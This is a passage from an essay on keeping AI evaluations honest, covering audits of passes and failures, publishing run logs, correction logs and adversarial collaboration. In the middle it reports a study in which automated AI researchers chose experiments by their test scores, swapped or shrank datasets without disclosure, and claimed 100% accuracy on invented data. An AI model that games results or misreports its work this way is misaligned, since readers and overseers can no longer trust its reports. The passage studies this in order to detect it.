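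The corrected score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. To reduce this error, she should check more passes, because each false pass in her sample stands for eight in the full set, while each false failure stands for only two. Reviewing 100 tasks still takes a lot of expert time, and the audit cannot correct errors that the reviewers miss.

### Publishing every run

Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every test item and every run, because an average can hide large differences in accuracy between groups. They cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

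Cleaning, documenting and maintaining these records takes work, and researchers worry that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. An AI evaluator also has to avoid leaking the questions to developers, which she can do by publishing a code for each question with its result and keeping the question private. Detailed results give optimists and sceptics more subsets to choose from, so Burnell and colleagues advise evaluators to name the important features of the test items in advance where possible.

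The best evidence here on how much full logs help a reader comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which tested two automated researchers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These are AI systems that design and run experiments and write papers about them. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods on validation data and use the test data only at the end. The study gave each system five completed experiments to choose from, then switched the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the switch, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing that experiment to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

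The systems also reduced or replaced datasets and did not always disclose this in their papers. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the test items, so a legitimate method should have scored no higher than about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%, in runs where it had used a reduced or invented dataset.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect such faults. For selective reporting, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. When it had only the paper from each project, it caught 32% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones, little better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

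Access to logs roughly doubled the number of faulty projects the auditor caught, but its flags would still often be wrong. If selective reporting affected 10 of 100 papers, the auditor would correctly flag about seven of them and wrongly flag about 24 others, so somebody would have to check each flag. The auditor was a language model, and human readers may do better or worse.

Logs may help less with human evaluators than with automated researchers, which work inside software that can record every step. A person can delete a run or choose a rule for reasons she never writes down. The harness should therefore number and record each run when it starts, so that a deleted run leaves a visible gap.

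### Keeping a log of corrections

Evaluators can also keep a public log of corrections, with the date, the old and new values, the reason for the change and what prompted the search. METR already lists corrections on its results page. A log takes very little work, and it lets readers see whether corrections usually go in one direction. If errors were equally likely to raise or lower scores, there would be a less than 1% chance that at least 12 of 14 corrections would raise scores.

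A log in which most corrections move scores in the same direction does not prove bias, because some kinds of error also affect scores mostly in one direction. Wrong answers in FrontierMath's key, for instance, almost always lowered scores. An evaluator can check for bias by comparing the log with her random audit. If she finds about as many false passes as false failures in the audit, but almost all the logged corrections raised scores, she has probably been looking mainly for errors that lowered them. The log cannot show changes she made before first publishing the score.

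### Testing with an opponent

*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* points out that a neutral comparison of statistical methods needs researchers who have no favourite and know all the methods about equally well. Such researchers are hard to find. One good comparison of two curve-fitting methods instead included experts in both among its authors. This resembles an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a test before they know its result.

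Suppose an optimist expects model B to solve 70% of a new set of tasks and a sceptic expects 45%. They agree on the tasks, the harness and how to treat cheating, and ask someone else to run the test. They agree that a score above 57.5% will count for the optimist and a score below it will count for the sceptic. With 25 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, so if one of them is exactly right, the score will still fall on the other's side about one time in ten. With 100 tasks, this will happen less than 1% of the time.

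They may still disagree about what the result means. A sceptic can accept that B solved 70% of the tasks but deny that the tasks resemble real work, so the two should also discuss this before the test. If some of the evidence is confidential, as it was in METR's assessment of Anthropic, an opponent also needs access to it.

Two teams may also analyse the same runs independently. Klein and Roodman think this is a good way to find errors but prevents bias less directly than blinding, because both teams may expect the same answer. Physicists can combine the methods by giving each team a different hidden offset. When the teams are ready to compare results, they switch to the same offset, which shows how far apart their results are without revealing the answer.

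| Practice | Distortion it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind analysis | Choosing exclusions and verdicts to suit a model or score | A separate data manager; some delay | Faults in the tasks or harness; transcripts that reveal the model |
| Multiverse analysis | Reporting only the most convenient analysis | Listing and justifying every choice | Errors common to every version |
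| Random audit of passes and failures | One-sided checking | Expert time, especially for passes | Faults that reviewers do not recognise |
| Item-level results and run logs | Hiding failed runs or unfavourable items | Preparing records; protecting questions | Decisions that nobody recorded |
| Correction log | Quietly changing published scores in one direction | Very little | Errors nobody looked for; changes before publication |
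| Adversarial collaboration | Changing the standard of proof after the result | Long negotiations; finding a willing opponent | Assumptions that both sides share |
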